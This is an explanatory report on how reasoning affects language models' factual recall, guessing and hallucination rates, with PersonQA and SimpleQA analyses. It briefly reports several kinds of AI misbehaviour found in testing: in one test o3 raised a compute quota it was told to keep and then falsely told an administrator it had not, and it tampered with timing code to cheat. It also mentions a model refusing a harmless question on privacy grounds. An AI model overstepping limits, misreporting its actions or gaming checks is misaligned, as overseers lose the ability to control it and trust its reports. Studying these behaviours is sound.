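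| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 41 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 35.3 | 51 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 | 67 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 91 |

Gemini 3 Pro had stored 98% of the facts and GPT-5 had stored 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite having stored them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With thinking, these shares fell to 11% for Gemini 3 Pro and 12% for GPT-5.

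Failures on rare facts were also mainly failures of recall. The researchers used page views as a stand-in for rarity and compared the least-viewed fifth of pages with the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Without thinking, it recalled 63% of the rare facts it had stored and 85% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. Multiplying the two rates for rare facts gives about 60% recalled without thinking. Another 35% were stored but not recalled, and only about 5% were not stored. Thinking raised recall of stored rare facts by 20 points and of stored popular facts by 11, which narrowed the recall gap to 12.5 points.

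The largest of Google's four Gemma 3 models, with 27 billion parameters, stored more facts than the smallest, with 1 billion, and was better at recalling what it had stored. The share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest. The last column of the table shows that the smallest model failed to recall 91% of the facts it had stored, while the largest failed to recall 41%. The share of all facts that were stored but not recalled rose from 13% to 32%, but only because the largest model had stored over five times as many facts. The researchers conclude instead that a larger model stores more but does not necessarily recall better.

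### How much the recall figures depend on the test

The test sets a stricter standard for recall than for storage, which makes the recall problem look larger. Without thinking, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it had stored and both reverse questions for 74%, but it passed all four for only about 65%. For someone who asks only direct questions, the failure rate is 17%, about half the roughly 35% under the strict standard.

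Models have trouble producing the name that answers a reverse question unaided, even when they have linked the two names in both directions. When given four possible answers, models did about as well on reverse questions as on direct ones, and nine of the 13 did better on the reverse ones.

The storage test may also count some guesses as stored facts. It supplies a paragraph of about a hundred words, and a capable model might guess the missing name from the context. The researchers tried to exclude guessable facts, and the smallest Gemma model passed the test for only 14% of the facts, so the paragraphs can't help a weak model much, though stronger models are better at using hints.

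The main limitation is that the facts come from Wikipedia, which developers almost certainly used to train all of these models. The researchers also used Google Search to check that each question had a single answer, which favours facts with some presence on the web. The finding that 95% or more of the facts are stored should therefore not be extended to facts that appear only once or twice in the training text.

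### Why thinking helps with a one-step fact

Nobody can derive a bassist's name by logic, so thinking must help in some other way. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that thinking made models trained to think more consistently right across their eight answers. This is evidence against the idea that thinking helps these models only by making their answers more varied, so that they hit on the right one more often. The researchers prompted the Gemma models, which have no such training, to reason step by step. Those models became more likely to be right at least once but less likely to be right most of the time. This suggests that reasoning training is part of what makes thinking useful for recall, although the two groups of models differ in many other ways.

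Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the mechanism. They used three models that can answer with thinking on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The questions were the 1,000 in SimpleQA Verified and another 1,000 simple ones from a set named EntityQuestions, such as who wrote a given book. The researchers drew 100 answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right. If each answer is right with probability *p*, that chance is

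$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Thinking raised the rate at which every model gave the correct answer at least once in 100 attempts, on both sets of questions, and in some cases nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B. This measure counts far more facts than a user who asks once will get, because a fact that a model produces only 1% of the time has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 answers. It therefore shows which facts a model can recall at all. Questions that needed several steps did not clearly benefit more than one-step questions, but few questions needed several steps.

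Part of the benefit comes from extra computation. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so writing more tokens before answering gives it more computation to find the fact. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. This meaningless text raised single-try accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered, not just being in thinking mode.

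With its real chain of thought, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% on almost the same questions, so filler text accounts for most of the improvement on a single try. Over many tries, filler of any length did worse than real thinking. Adding more filler also stopped helping beyond a certain length. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,048 tokens and then declined steadily.

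The rest of the benefit comes from what the model writes. Without thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly named "Jitari Malla" as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming, because recalling related facts makes the wanted one easier to recall. They extracted the facts from each chain of thought, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with thinking turned off. In the Nepal example, the model named the tenth king correctly when given a list that left him out, but named the seventh when given filler of the same length.

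On both sets of questions, these lists helped considerably more than filler of the same length. The researchers had left in statements that mentioned the answer without connecting it to the question, and those statements could have served as hints. When the researchers removed every mention of the answer, the lists helped less, but still clearly more than filler.

### How an invented detail spreads to the answer

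The facts that prime the answer come from the model's own memory, so some are false. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from 100 chains of thought per question and had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each one with a web search. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the chains whose facts were all correct led to the right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

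Hard questions could explain much of this gap, since a model that knows little about a subject will get both the details and the answer wrong. The researchers therefore compared chains of thought about the same question. For each question, they plotted the share of right answers from chains with a false fact against the share from chains without one. If false facts made no difference, the points would lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. For a line through the origin, a slope of 0.84 would mean that if the model gets a question right in 50% of chains without a false fact, it gets it right in 42% of chains with one.

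The effect is real but probably much smaller than the raw gap, and some of it may be an artefact. The comparison includes questions with as few as ten chains of each kind, and random error in such small samples flattens a fitted line. The checker also counted a statement as false if it found no evidence for it, so it probably counted some true but obscure details as inventions.

Gekhman and colleagues calculate that using only chains of thought whose facts were all correct would raise accuracy modestly, from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. But checking those facts takes a web search, which the model could use to look up the answer directly. The researchers suggest rewarding correct intermediate facts during training instead.

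### Longer thinking and more attempts

Neither of these studies examined declining to answer in much depth. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied how long 14 reasoning models thought and recorded their right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. They changed a built-in effort setting for some models and a limit on thinking tokens for others. With open models such as Qwen3-8B, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop thinking. They used 800 SimpleQA questions and two other closed-book tests, and told most models to answer only when sure. They dropped that instruction for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which declined over 80% of the questions when given it.

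Thinking longer made most models little or no more accurate. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much at its highest setting as at its lowest, but was about equally accurate. Google's two Gemini 2.5 models improved by over 6 points on SimpleQA, mainly because the lowest limit had cut their thinking off before they finished.

More reasoning often increased the share of wrong answers. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings on SimpleQA, that share rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. Almost all of gpt-oss-20b's increase came from attempting more questions, as 95% of its new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at the lowest setting. It seldom replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

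Two other models made fewer errors with longer thinking, mostly because they declined to answer more often. Grok-3 mini's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by 4 percentage points, and that of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, fell by 12. In 93% and 89% of the cases where an error disappeared, respectively, the model had declined rather than found the right answer. So longer thinking makes some models more willing to answer and others less willing.

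The chains of thought from gpt-oss-20b suggest how a model becomes more willing to answer. Asked when a researcher was honoured by AAAI, a scientific society for AI, the model declined at low reasoning effort. At high effort, it went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong. It also cited a list on the society's website, which it could not open. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, the human tendency to look for support for what one already believes. The citation is the same kind of invented detail that Gekhman and colleagues measured.

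They also report that the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the chain of thought at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. Because the high-effort chain was eight times as long, the wrong answer actually came later, after about three times as many tokens. The text after the first guess grew even more, and in it the model repeated its guess and added details.

Extra computation can reduce guessing. Zhao and colleagues also had models answer each question up to 15 times independently and took the most common response. This lowered the share of wrong answers for all five models they tried, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini, again mostly through abstention. One likely reason is that separate attempts at an unknown fact disagree, whereas a single long chain of thought builds on its own earlier claims.

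### A limit on what thinking can add

Zhao and colleagues explain the flat accuracy with a theorem from information theory. They consider facts without any pattern, such as strangers' birthdays, and a trained model that has no access to outside sources. Whatever the model writes while thinking comes from its parameters, and its answer comes from what it has written. Information about the true answer can be lost along this chain but never gained:

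$$I(A;\hat{R}) \le I(A;T) \le I(A;\hat{p})$$

Here *A* is the true answer, $\hat{p}$ is the trained model, *T* is everything it writes while thinking and $\hat{R}$ is its final response. *I* is the mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, for a given question. A standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a limit on accuracy. If there are *m* equally likely answers, then

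$$\Pr(\text{not correct}) \ge 1 - \frac{I(A;\hat{p}) + 1}{\log_2 m}$$

A birthday has 365 possible answers, so log₂ *m* is about 8.5 bits. If the model holds no information about a person's birthday, the formula gives a minimum failure rate of 88%. The true rate is 364 in 365, so the bound is loose, but no amount of thinking can bring the failure rate below it. If the model holds 4 bits, the minimum drops to about 41%. If it has stored the whole birthday, the formula sets no minimum.

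"Not correct" includes declining to answer, so the theorem alone doesn't imply more fabrication. Whether fabrication rises depends on how often the model answers. Suppose a model knows nothing about a set of birthdays, and longer thinking leads it to answer 60% of the questions instead of 20%. Its accuracy stays near zero, so the share of questions it answers wrongly rises by almost 40 percentage points.

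The theorem is sound, but it probably doesn't fully explain why accuracy levels off. It only constrains a model that lacks information, and GPT-5 had stored 95% of the facts in the Wikipedia test. Many SimpleQA questions also have Wikipedia pages as sources, so some of the questions that GPT-5 still misses after long thinking may concern facts that it has stored but doesn't recall. Zhao and colleagues allow for the possibility that a model has information it hasn't fully used.

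In an experiment on 200 hard research questions, longer thinking helped GPT-5 mini only when it had a search tool. With search, longer thinking raised its accuracy from 41% to 53% and cut wrong answers from 17% to 8%. Without search, it wrote nearly 20 times as much, but its accuracy did not change and its share of wrong answers rose by over 10 percentage points.

### Turning thinking on compared with making it longer

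The studies mostly measured different changes, which is why they seem to disagree about whether thinking helps. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* and *Thinking to Recall* compared thinking with no thinking, while the main experiments of Zhao and colleagues compared short thinking with long thinking. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues also turned thinking off in six models, and the results on SimpleQA connect the two findings. In these results, "on" means short thinking, and the guessing rates are calculated from the published percentages.

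| Model | Correct, off → on (%) | Wrong, off → on (%) | Guessing rate, off → on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 31 → 25 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 97 → 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 33 → 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 49 → 62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 80 → 31 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 51 → 34 |

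About 480 tokens of thinking doubled GPT-5's accuracy and cut its wrong answers by two fifths. Increasing its effort from low to high then raised the share of wrong answers by about 9 percentage points. This returned the share to roughly its level without thinking, but GPT-5 still answered about twice as many questions correctly as it did without thinking. For GPT-5 mini, turning thinking on lowered the share of wrong answers by 42 percentage points, and thinking longer then raised it by about 15 points.

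One would expect this if a short chain of thought recovers most of the facts that thinking can recover. Gemini 3 Pro recalled about 60% of rare Wikipedia facts without thinking and another 19% with it. It had either never stored the remaining 21% or had stored them but still couldn't recall them. On questions about facts like these, further thinking does little except make a model more likely to guess.

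Turning thinking on did not improve every model, however. Gemini 2.5 Flash's right answers rose by 10 percentage points and its wrong answers by 19, because without thinking it had declined to answer over 58% of the questions. The two small Qwen models became no more accurate, probably because they had stored few of the facts, but they declined far more often. Even short thinking can therefore raise or lower the guessing rate.

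The instruction to answer only when sure might also have hidden some gains from longer thinking, since a model could recall a fact and still decline to state it. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested four models without the instruction. All four gave many more wrong answers, over 90% for Qwen3-8B, and longer thinking still did not consistently raise accuracy.

### Effort settings on newer models

The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones seem to handle long thinking better. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 at three effort settings on AA-Omniscience v1.1. The share of wrong answers equals the accuracy minus the net score.

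| Effort setting | Correct (%) | Net score | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77 | 64 | 13 |
| Extra high | 78 | 65 | 13 |
| Max | 79 | 67 | 12 |

From high to max, right answers rose by about 2 points, which could be partly chance. Wrong answers did not rise, and an increase like the ones in GPT-5 mini or gpt-oss-20b would have been easy to see.

For recall, high effort already seems to be enough for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On the first edition of the test, Artificial Analysis gave it a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at extra high. Max effort did not make the top three, so it scored no more than 43. The one-point drop could be chance, but the extra thinking clearly made little difference. It helped slightly on Artificial Analysis' general set of tests, which includes coding and physics. According to the company's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's overall score on that set rose from 55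 at high effort to 57 at max, while the text it wrote more than doubled, from 25.6 million tokens to 54.3 million.

The net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, doesn't show on its own how a model's answers changed. If longer thinking leads a model to attempt another 4% of the questions, adding 3 percentage points of correct answers and 1 of wrong answers, its net score rises by 2 points. If it adds 1 point of correct answers and 3 of wrong answers, the score falls by 2. Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, rises in both cases.

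A high effort setting need not produce many guesses. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a guessing rate of 4% at high effort, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the same rate at medium effort. The next-lowest rate in the ranking is 8%, from a different model, so any other Carbon setting in the ranking must have a rate of about 8% or more. Carbon may therefore guess more when it thinks longer, but its rate at medium effort is very low.

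Differences between models are much larger than differences between the effort settings of one model. For example, the guessing rate was 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with both tested at max effort. Since the setting was the same, something OpenAI changed in building Astra must have made it decline more often. Artificial Analysis found that Astra's accuracy was 4 points higher, so it reduced its errors without giving fewer correct answers.

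## The OpenAI reasoning models that made up more about people

When OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it reported that both made up more about people than its earlier reasoning model, o1. On a test called PersonQA, o1 gave wrong answers to 16% of the questions, o3 to 33% and o4-mini to 48%. Reasoning training may have caused the increase, but the published figures don't rule out other causes.

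### What OpenAI has disclosed about PersonQA

PersonQA is an internal OpenAI test, which the company describes in one sentence as a set of questions and publicly available facts about people that measures a model's accuracy on the answers it attempts. OpenAI's system cards don't include sample questions, the grading rules or the number of questions. OpenAI also doesn't state in them whether the prompt tells models they may decline to answer. Telling them so can greatly change how many wrong answers they give.

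Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how obscure PersonQA's facts are either. "Publicly available" could describe a president's birthplace or the birthday of a little-known academic. Most OpenAI models score higher on PersonQA than on SimpleQA, so its facts are probably less obscure on average than SimpleQA's.

The models almost certainly had no web search. OpenAI does not state this in the April card, but o3 scored only 49% on SimpleQA in the same table. In a joint exercise with Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) reported that SimpleQA is almost trivial for models with browsing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published four months after the o3 card, states that its own runs of both tests did not use browsing.

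### More right answers and many more wrong ones

The table shows the April results. OpenAI published the "correct" and "wrong" columns, and the other three can be calculated from them if both are shares of all questions.

| Test | Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) | Correct among attempted (%) | Guessing rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 75 | 30 |
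| PersonQA | o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 64 | 80 |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 | 43 | 75 |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47 | 44 | 9 | 52 | 83 |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49 | 51 | 0 | 49 | 100 |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20 | 79 | 1 | 20 | 99 |

Out of every 100 PersonQA questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, which added 12 right answers and 17 wrong ones. When the models didn't produce the right answer, o1 guessed 30% of the time and o3 guessed 80%. If o3 had kept o1's guessing rate, its higher accuracy would have reduced wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, so the extra guessing accounts for more than the whole increase in wrong answers.

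It is less clear that o3 knew more about people. As with Claude Fable 5.1, the gain could come entirely from attempting more questions. If o1 had attempted 29 more questions per 100 and got 12 of them right, it would have matched o3's results. On SimpleQA, where o1 declined only 9% of the questions, o3 was 2 points more accurate. So o3 may have known somewhat more than o1, but the 12-point gain on PersonQA probably overstates the difference.

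OpenAI described the increase in errors on SimpleQA as minor. The share of wrong answers was only 7 percentage points higher for o1's successor than for o1. One reason the increase was small is that o1 already answered wrongly, instead of abstaining, on 83% of the questions it didn't get right, so its successor could add few errors by abstaining less.

### How far the percentages can be trusted

OpenAI's denominators are somewhat unclear. The April card describes both tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but the two rates can't both be shares of attempted answers, because they would then add up to 100% for every model. For o1 on PersonQA, they add up to 63%.

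Accuracy could still be a share of all questions while the hallucination rate is a share of attempted answers. The April figures do not rule this out. Even o3's SimpleQA rates, which add up to 100%, would look the same, since a model that attempts everything has the same rate either way. On this reading, the share of questions a model attempted is

$$\text{attempted} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 - \text{hallucination rate}}$$

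That gives 56% for o1 and 88% for o3 on PersonQA. The guessing rate would be 17% for o1 and 71% for o3, so o3 would still have guessed far more often. The simpler reading fits the gpt-oss card better, where OpenAI defines accuracy as whether the model answered correctly and the hallucination rate as whether it answered incorrectly.

The results also change from one system card to the next. In the GPT-4.5 system card from February 2025, OpenAI (2025) gave o1 an accuracy of 55% and a hallucination rate of 20% on PersonQA, compared with 47% and 16% in April. The accuracy of o4-mini was 36% in both April and August, but its hallucination rate fell from 48% to 36%. OpenAI notes that it tests the latest versions of models already in use, so scores may differ from those at launch. It may also have changed the test or the grader.

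With the February figures for o1, wrong answers still increase from o1 to o3, by 13 points instead of 17, and the guessing rate still rises, from 44% to 80%. The April difference is also unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI hasn't published the number of questions, but even with only 100, a gap as large as the one between 16% and 33% would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times.

### GPT-4.5 and the other models

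OpenAI published PersonQA results for several other models before and after it released o3. GPT-4.5, from February 2025, is a chat model that OpenAI improved mainly by scaling up pre-training and described as its largest and most knowledgeable model yet. o3-mini, from January 2025, is a small reasoning model for which OpenAI (2025) reported only PersonQA results. The two gpt-oss models are open-weight reasoning models with 20.9 billion and 116.8 billion parameters.

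The SimpleQA figures for GPT-4.5 and o3-mini come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5*. Those for GPT-4o mini and o1-mini come from Wei and colleagues, who may have tested earlier versions. The guessing rates are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | PersonQA correct (%) | PersonQA wrong (%) | PersonQA guessing rate (%) | SimpleQA correct (%) | SimpleQA wrong (%) | SimpleQA guessing rate (%) |
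|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 28.4 | 52.4 | 73 | 8.6 | 90.5 | 99 |
| o1-mini | 19.6 | 27.4 | 34 | 8.1 | 63.4 | 69 |
| o3-mini | 21.7 | 14.8 | 19 | 15.0 | 80.3 | 94 |
| GPT-4.5 | 78 | 19 | 86 | 62.5 | 37.1 | 99 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15.5 | 53.2 | 63 | 6.7 | 91.4 | 98 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.8 | 49.1 | 70 | 16.8 | 78.2 | 94 |
| o4-mini (August) | 35.6 | 36.1 | 56 | 23.4 | 75.0 | 98 |

GPT-4.5 made fewer errors about people than o3 even though it was slightly more likely to guess. It declined only about 3% of the PersonQA questions but answered 78% correctly, which left about 19% wrong. Compared with the February figures for o1, its share of wrong answers was about the same and its share of right answers was 23 points higher. On SimpleQA, both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 attempted nearly every question. Accuracy rose from 38.2% for GPT-4o to 62.5% for GPT-4.5, and wrong answers fell by about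 the same amount, from 61.8% to 37.1%.

More pre-training can therefore reduce fabrication without making a model more likely to decline to answer. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because OpenAI also used new post-training techniques for GPT-4.5 and has not published its parameter count.

Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o on PersonQA is riskier because one of OpenAI's cards probably has the wrong label. The GPT-4.5 card lists GPT-4o at 28% correct and 52% wrong, the same figures the o3-mini card gives for GPT-4o mini. The 28% score fits GPT-4o mini better, since GPT-4o is over four times as accurate as GPT-4o mini on SimpleQA.

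The sizes of the gpt-oss models are known. The larger one has more than five times as many parameters, and its share of correct answers on PersonQA was 14 points higher, but its share of wrong answers was only 4 points lower. It also declined fewer questions. If it had guessed at the same rate as the smaller model, it would have answered about 44% of the questions wrong instead of 49%, so its more frequent guessing cancelled about half of the benefit of knowing more. On SimpleQA, where both models guessed nearly all the time, the larger model's share of wrong answers was 13 points lower.

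### Testing the explanations

OpenAI's explanation is that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", some accurate and some not. The abstention figures support this, but the explanation only describes the change, not its cause. OpenAI said more research was needed to understand the cause.

OpenAI said it expected o4-mini's result because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. o4-mini's lower accuracy fits that explanation but accounts for few of its errors. If it had guessed as rarely as o1, it would have given wrong answers to about 19% of the PersonQA questions, only 3 points more than o1 did. The remaining 29 points come from its higher guessing rate. o3-mini is further evidence against the size explanation. It was less accurate than o4-mini but gave wrong answers to only 14.8% of the questions, fewer than o1, because it declined almost two thirds of them.

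Training rewards could explain the guessing, since right-or-wrong scoring favours it. But OpenAI also trained o1 and o3-mini with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, and both had low guessing rates on PersonQA, so this kind of training doesn't always produce a model that guesses about people. OpenAI may have trained o3 with more reinforcement learning or different rewards, but it has not published those details.

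The gpt-oss models offer some support for the reward explanation. OpenAI trained them with techniques similar to o3's, and their guessing rates on PersonQA were 63% and 70%. Yet GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.5, which are not reasoning models, guessed even more often. High guessing rates seem common among OpenAI's models, with o1, o1-mini and o3-mini as the exceptions. Something in the training of those three models led them to decline questions about people, and it was less present in the training of the later reasoning models.

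That something may have been specific to people. o3-mini declined nearly 64% of the PersonQA questions but only about 5% of the SimpleQA questions. If it had declined because it was unsure, one would expect it to decline more often on SimpleQA, where only 16% of its attempts were right, compared with 59% on PersonQA. It may have declined some questions about people to protect their privacy. OpenAI filters personal information out of its training data and tests whether models withhold sensitive personal details. Other companies' models sometimes take such caution too far. When OpenAI asked Claude Sonnet 4 which building the Indian YouTuber Dhruv Rathee got married in, it declined for privacy reasons, while Claude Opus 4 answered correctly.

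If training made o3 less cautious about harmless questions of this kind, it would have answered more of them, some correctly and some incorrectly. But o3 was slightly better than o1 at withholding sensitive personal data in OpenAI's tests, so it did not become careless about privacy in general. The two tests may also use different prompts, which could explain some of o3-mini's unusual pattern.

In its joint exercise with Anthropic, OpenAI suggested another cause, which is that it optimizes its models on the assumption that they can browse the web. Without browsing, they face a situation unlike their training. This fits the timing, because using tools within the chain of thought was the main new ability of o3 and o4-mini. A model that can usually look up a birthday gets little training in judging whether it remembers one. But this can't be the only reason models guess, since Wei and colleagues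 found in 2024 that GPT-4o attempted 99% of the SimpleQA questions.

Outside organizations also tested o3 before its release, and some of their results concern its honesty. Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, tested o3 and o4-mini. In one test, Apollo gave a model 100 computing credits and told it not to change the quota. The model raised the quota to 500 and later told an administrator that it had kept to the original limit. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, found that o3 tried to cheat on roughly 1% of its task attempts, for example by tampering with the code that timed its work.

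A false report about the model's own actions differs from a wrong birthday because the model had the true information available. Apollo also found that o3 and o4-mini schemed less than o1 in its tests, even though they made more errors on PersonQA than o1 had. A general decline in honesty therefore explains the PersonQA results poorly. METR's finding fits the idea that training taught o3 to pursue rewards in unwanted ways, but it is little evidence about when the model declines a factual question.

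The published data thus show that o4-mini's errors come mostly from guessing and not from its size. The data can't be used to separate the effects of rewards, tool use and caution about personal information, because OpenAI changed several things at once between o1 and o3. Separating these effects would require training copies of the same model that differ in only one of these respects and asking each the same questions.

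### A documented test with similar results

In August 2025, OpenAI described another test about people in much more detail. The Person Hallucinations Test takes facts from Wikidata, such as birth dates, citizenship, spouses and doctoral advisors, and inserts names into standard prompts. Some prompts ask for a single fact, such as a date for someone's Wikipedia-style infobox, and others ask for a short biography. A response with any wrong detail counts as a hallucination. Models may decline to answer, and they can't browse the web. OpenAI does not explain how this test relates to PersonQA.

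o3 and o4-mini again made up a lot. They declined far less often than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, by almost a factor of ten. o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct responses as the Claude models, but also more hallucinated ones. OpenAI's chat models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both did better than its two reasoning models, and GPT-4o did best of all. The exercise did not include o1, so it can't confirm the increase from o1 to o3.

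OpenAI's examples show how a user can gain or lose when a model answers instead of declining. Asked for a biography of the sculptor Sarah Fisher Ames, o3 gave her birth name and an account of her career that OpenAI counted as correct, while Opus 4 declined to write one. Asked how "the allegations" had affected the career of the poet Asa Benveniste, o3 accepted that there had been allegations and said they came too late to affect it because he had died in 1990. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 corrected the false premise, and both Claude models declined.

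The strict scoring makes a high error rate more likely for a model that writes longer biographies. If each detail has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a response with one detail is wrong 5% of the time and a response with ten details 40% of the time. A model that includes more detail could therefore score worse without being less reliable on each fact.

### The headlines and what followed

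A few days after the release, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) wrote that the doubling from o1 to o3 was interesting, but he doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines. He also noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of the test. At that point, the hallucination section of the card contained only the PersonQA results. OpenAI later added SimpleQA results and remarked that the effect appeared minor there.

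Willison's caution was reasonable. The headlines also overstated the result by comparing the new models with "previous models" in general. The increase was relative to o1 and o3-mini, which had been unusually likely to decline questions about people. GPT-4o mini had answered 52% of the PersonQA questions wrong, more than either o3 or o4-mini, and o3 gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o on SimpleQA. Still, the later evidence doesn't suggest that the PersonQA result was a fluke. Errors also rose on SimpleQA, and the two new models did worse than OpenAI's chat models on the documented test about people.

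OpenAI appears to have stopped reporting PersonQA for new models. In 2025, the company launched a safety evaluations hub, which Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* said OpenAI should update regularly. The hub named SimpleQA and PersonQA as its two hallucination tests. But the latest PersonQA figures OpenAI seems to have published are in the gpt-oss card from August 2025, where o4-mini had the lowest hallucination rate, at 36%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which compares an August and an October version of GPT-5, reports only SimpleQA. Without newer scores or the PersonQA questions, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI's current models still guess as often as o3 did on that test.

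## How reinforcement learning changes when a model answers

Experiments on open models show the effect of reinforcement learning more clearly than OpenAI's scores for o1 and o3, because researchers can test the same model before and after training. The results point to two opposing effects. Rewarding correct answers makes models decline less often, but it can also make them better at recalling stored facts.

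### Why guessing pays

Suppose a training run gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, the model scores *p* on average by answering and 0 by declining, so guessing raises its expected score whenever *p* is above zero. *TIAR* (2026) compares the resulting model to a good test-taker, who never leaves a question blank.

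Now suppose that a wrong answer costs *λ* points. The average reward for answering becomes

$$p - \lambda(1 - p)$$

which is above zero only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, as in the net score of AA-Omniscience, answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 50%. A 9-point penalty raises that threshold to 90%.

The table applies this to a question about a little-known academic's birthday. It gives the average reward for answering at four levels of confidence. Declining always earns 0.

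| Confidence in the best date | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (a random date) | 0.003 | −0.99 | −8.97 |
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

With no penalty, even a random date scores slightly more on average than declining. With a penalty of 9, the model should answer only in the last row. The threshold works only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 95% confident but right only 70% of the time would answer and lose an average of 2 points per question.

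### How the reward reaches the model

Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from DeepSeek. The model answers each question several times, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely.

Suppose a model tries the birthday question eight times, and gives the right date twice, a wrong date three times and "I don't know" three times. With no penalty for wrong dates, the average reward is 0.25. The right answers are 0.75 above it, while the wrong dates and the "I don't know" responses are all 0.25 below it, so training discourages declining as much as making up a date. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong date, the average is about −3.1, so declining is about 3.1 points above it and becomes more likely.

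If all eight attempts fail, they all earn 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. This usually happens with a birthday the model has never seen, since eight random dates include the right one only about 2% of the time. In the extreme case, a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no signal to change it, as Li and Ng (2025) prove in *The Hallucination Dilemma*. This explains why such training fails to correct some errors, but not why a model would make more of them.

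Reinforcement learning discourages declining mainly on questions that a model gets right on some attempts, and mathematics training has many of these. Every problem has an answer that software can check, so declining never earns a reward. The model uses many of the same parameters for hard mathematics problems and questions about people, so training that makes "I don't know" less likely on the problems may also make it less likely on the questions. Training only on mathematics problems does nothing to preserve the model's tendency to decline factual questions.

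### Refusals after training on mathematics

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether the habit carries over. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems, each with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. They then asked the models questions that have no answer. Two of their tests use mathematics problems that lack necessary information or contradict themselves. The third, SelfAware, has factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located.

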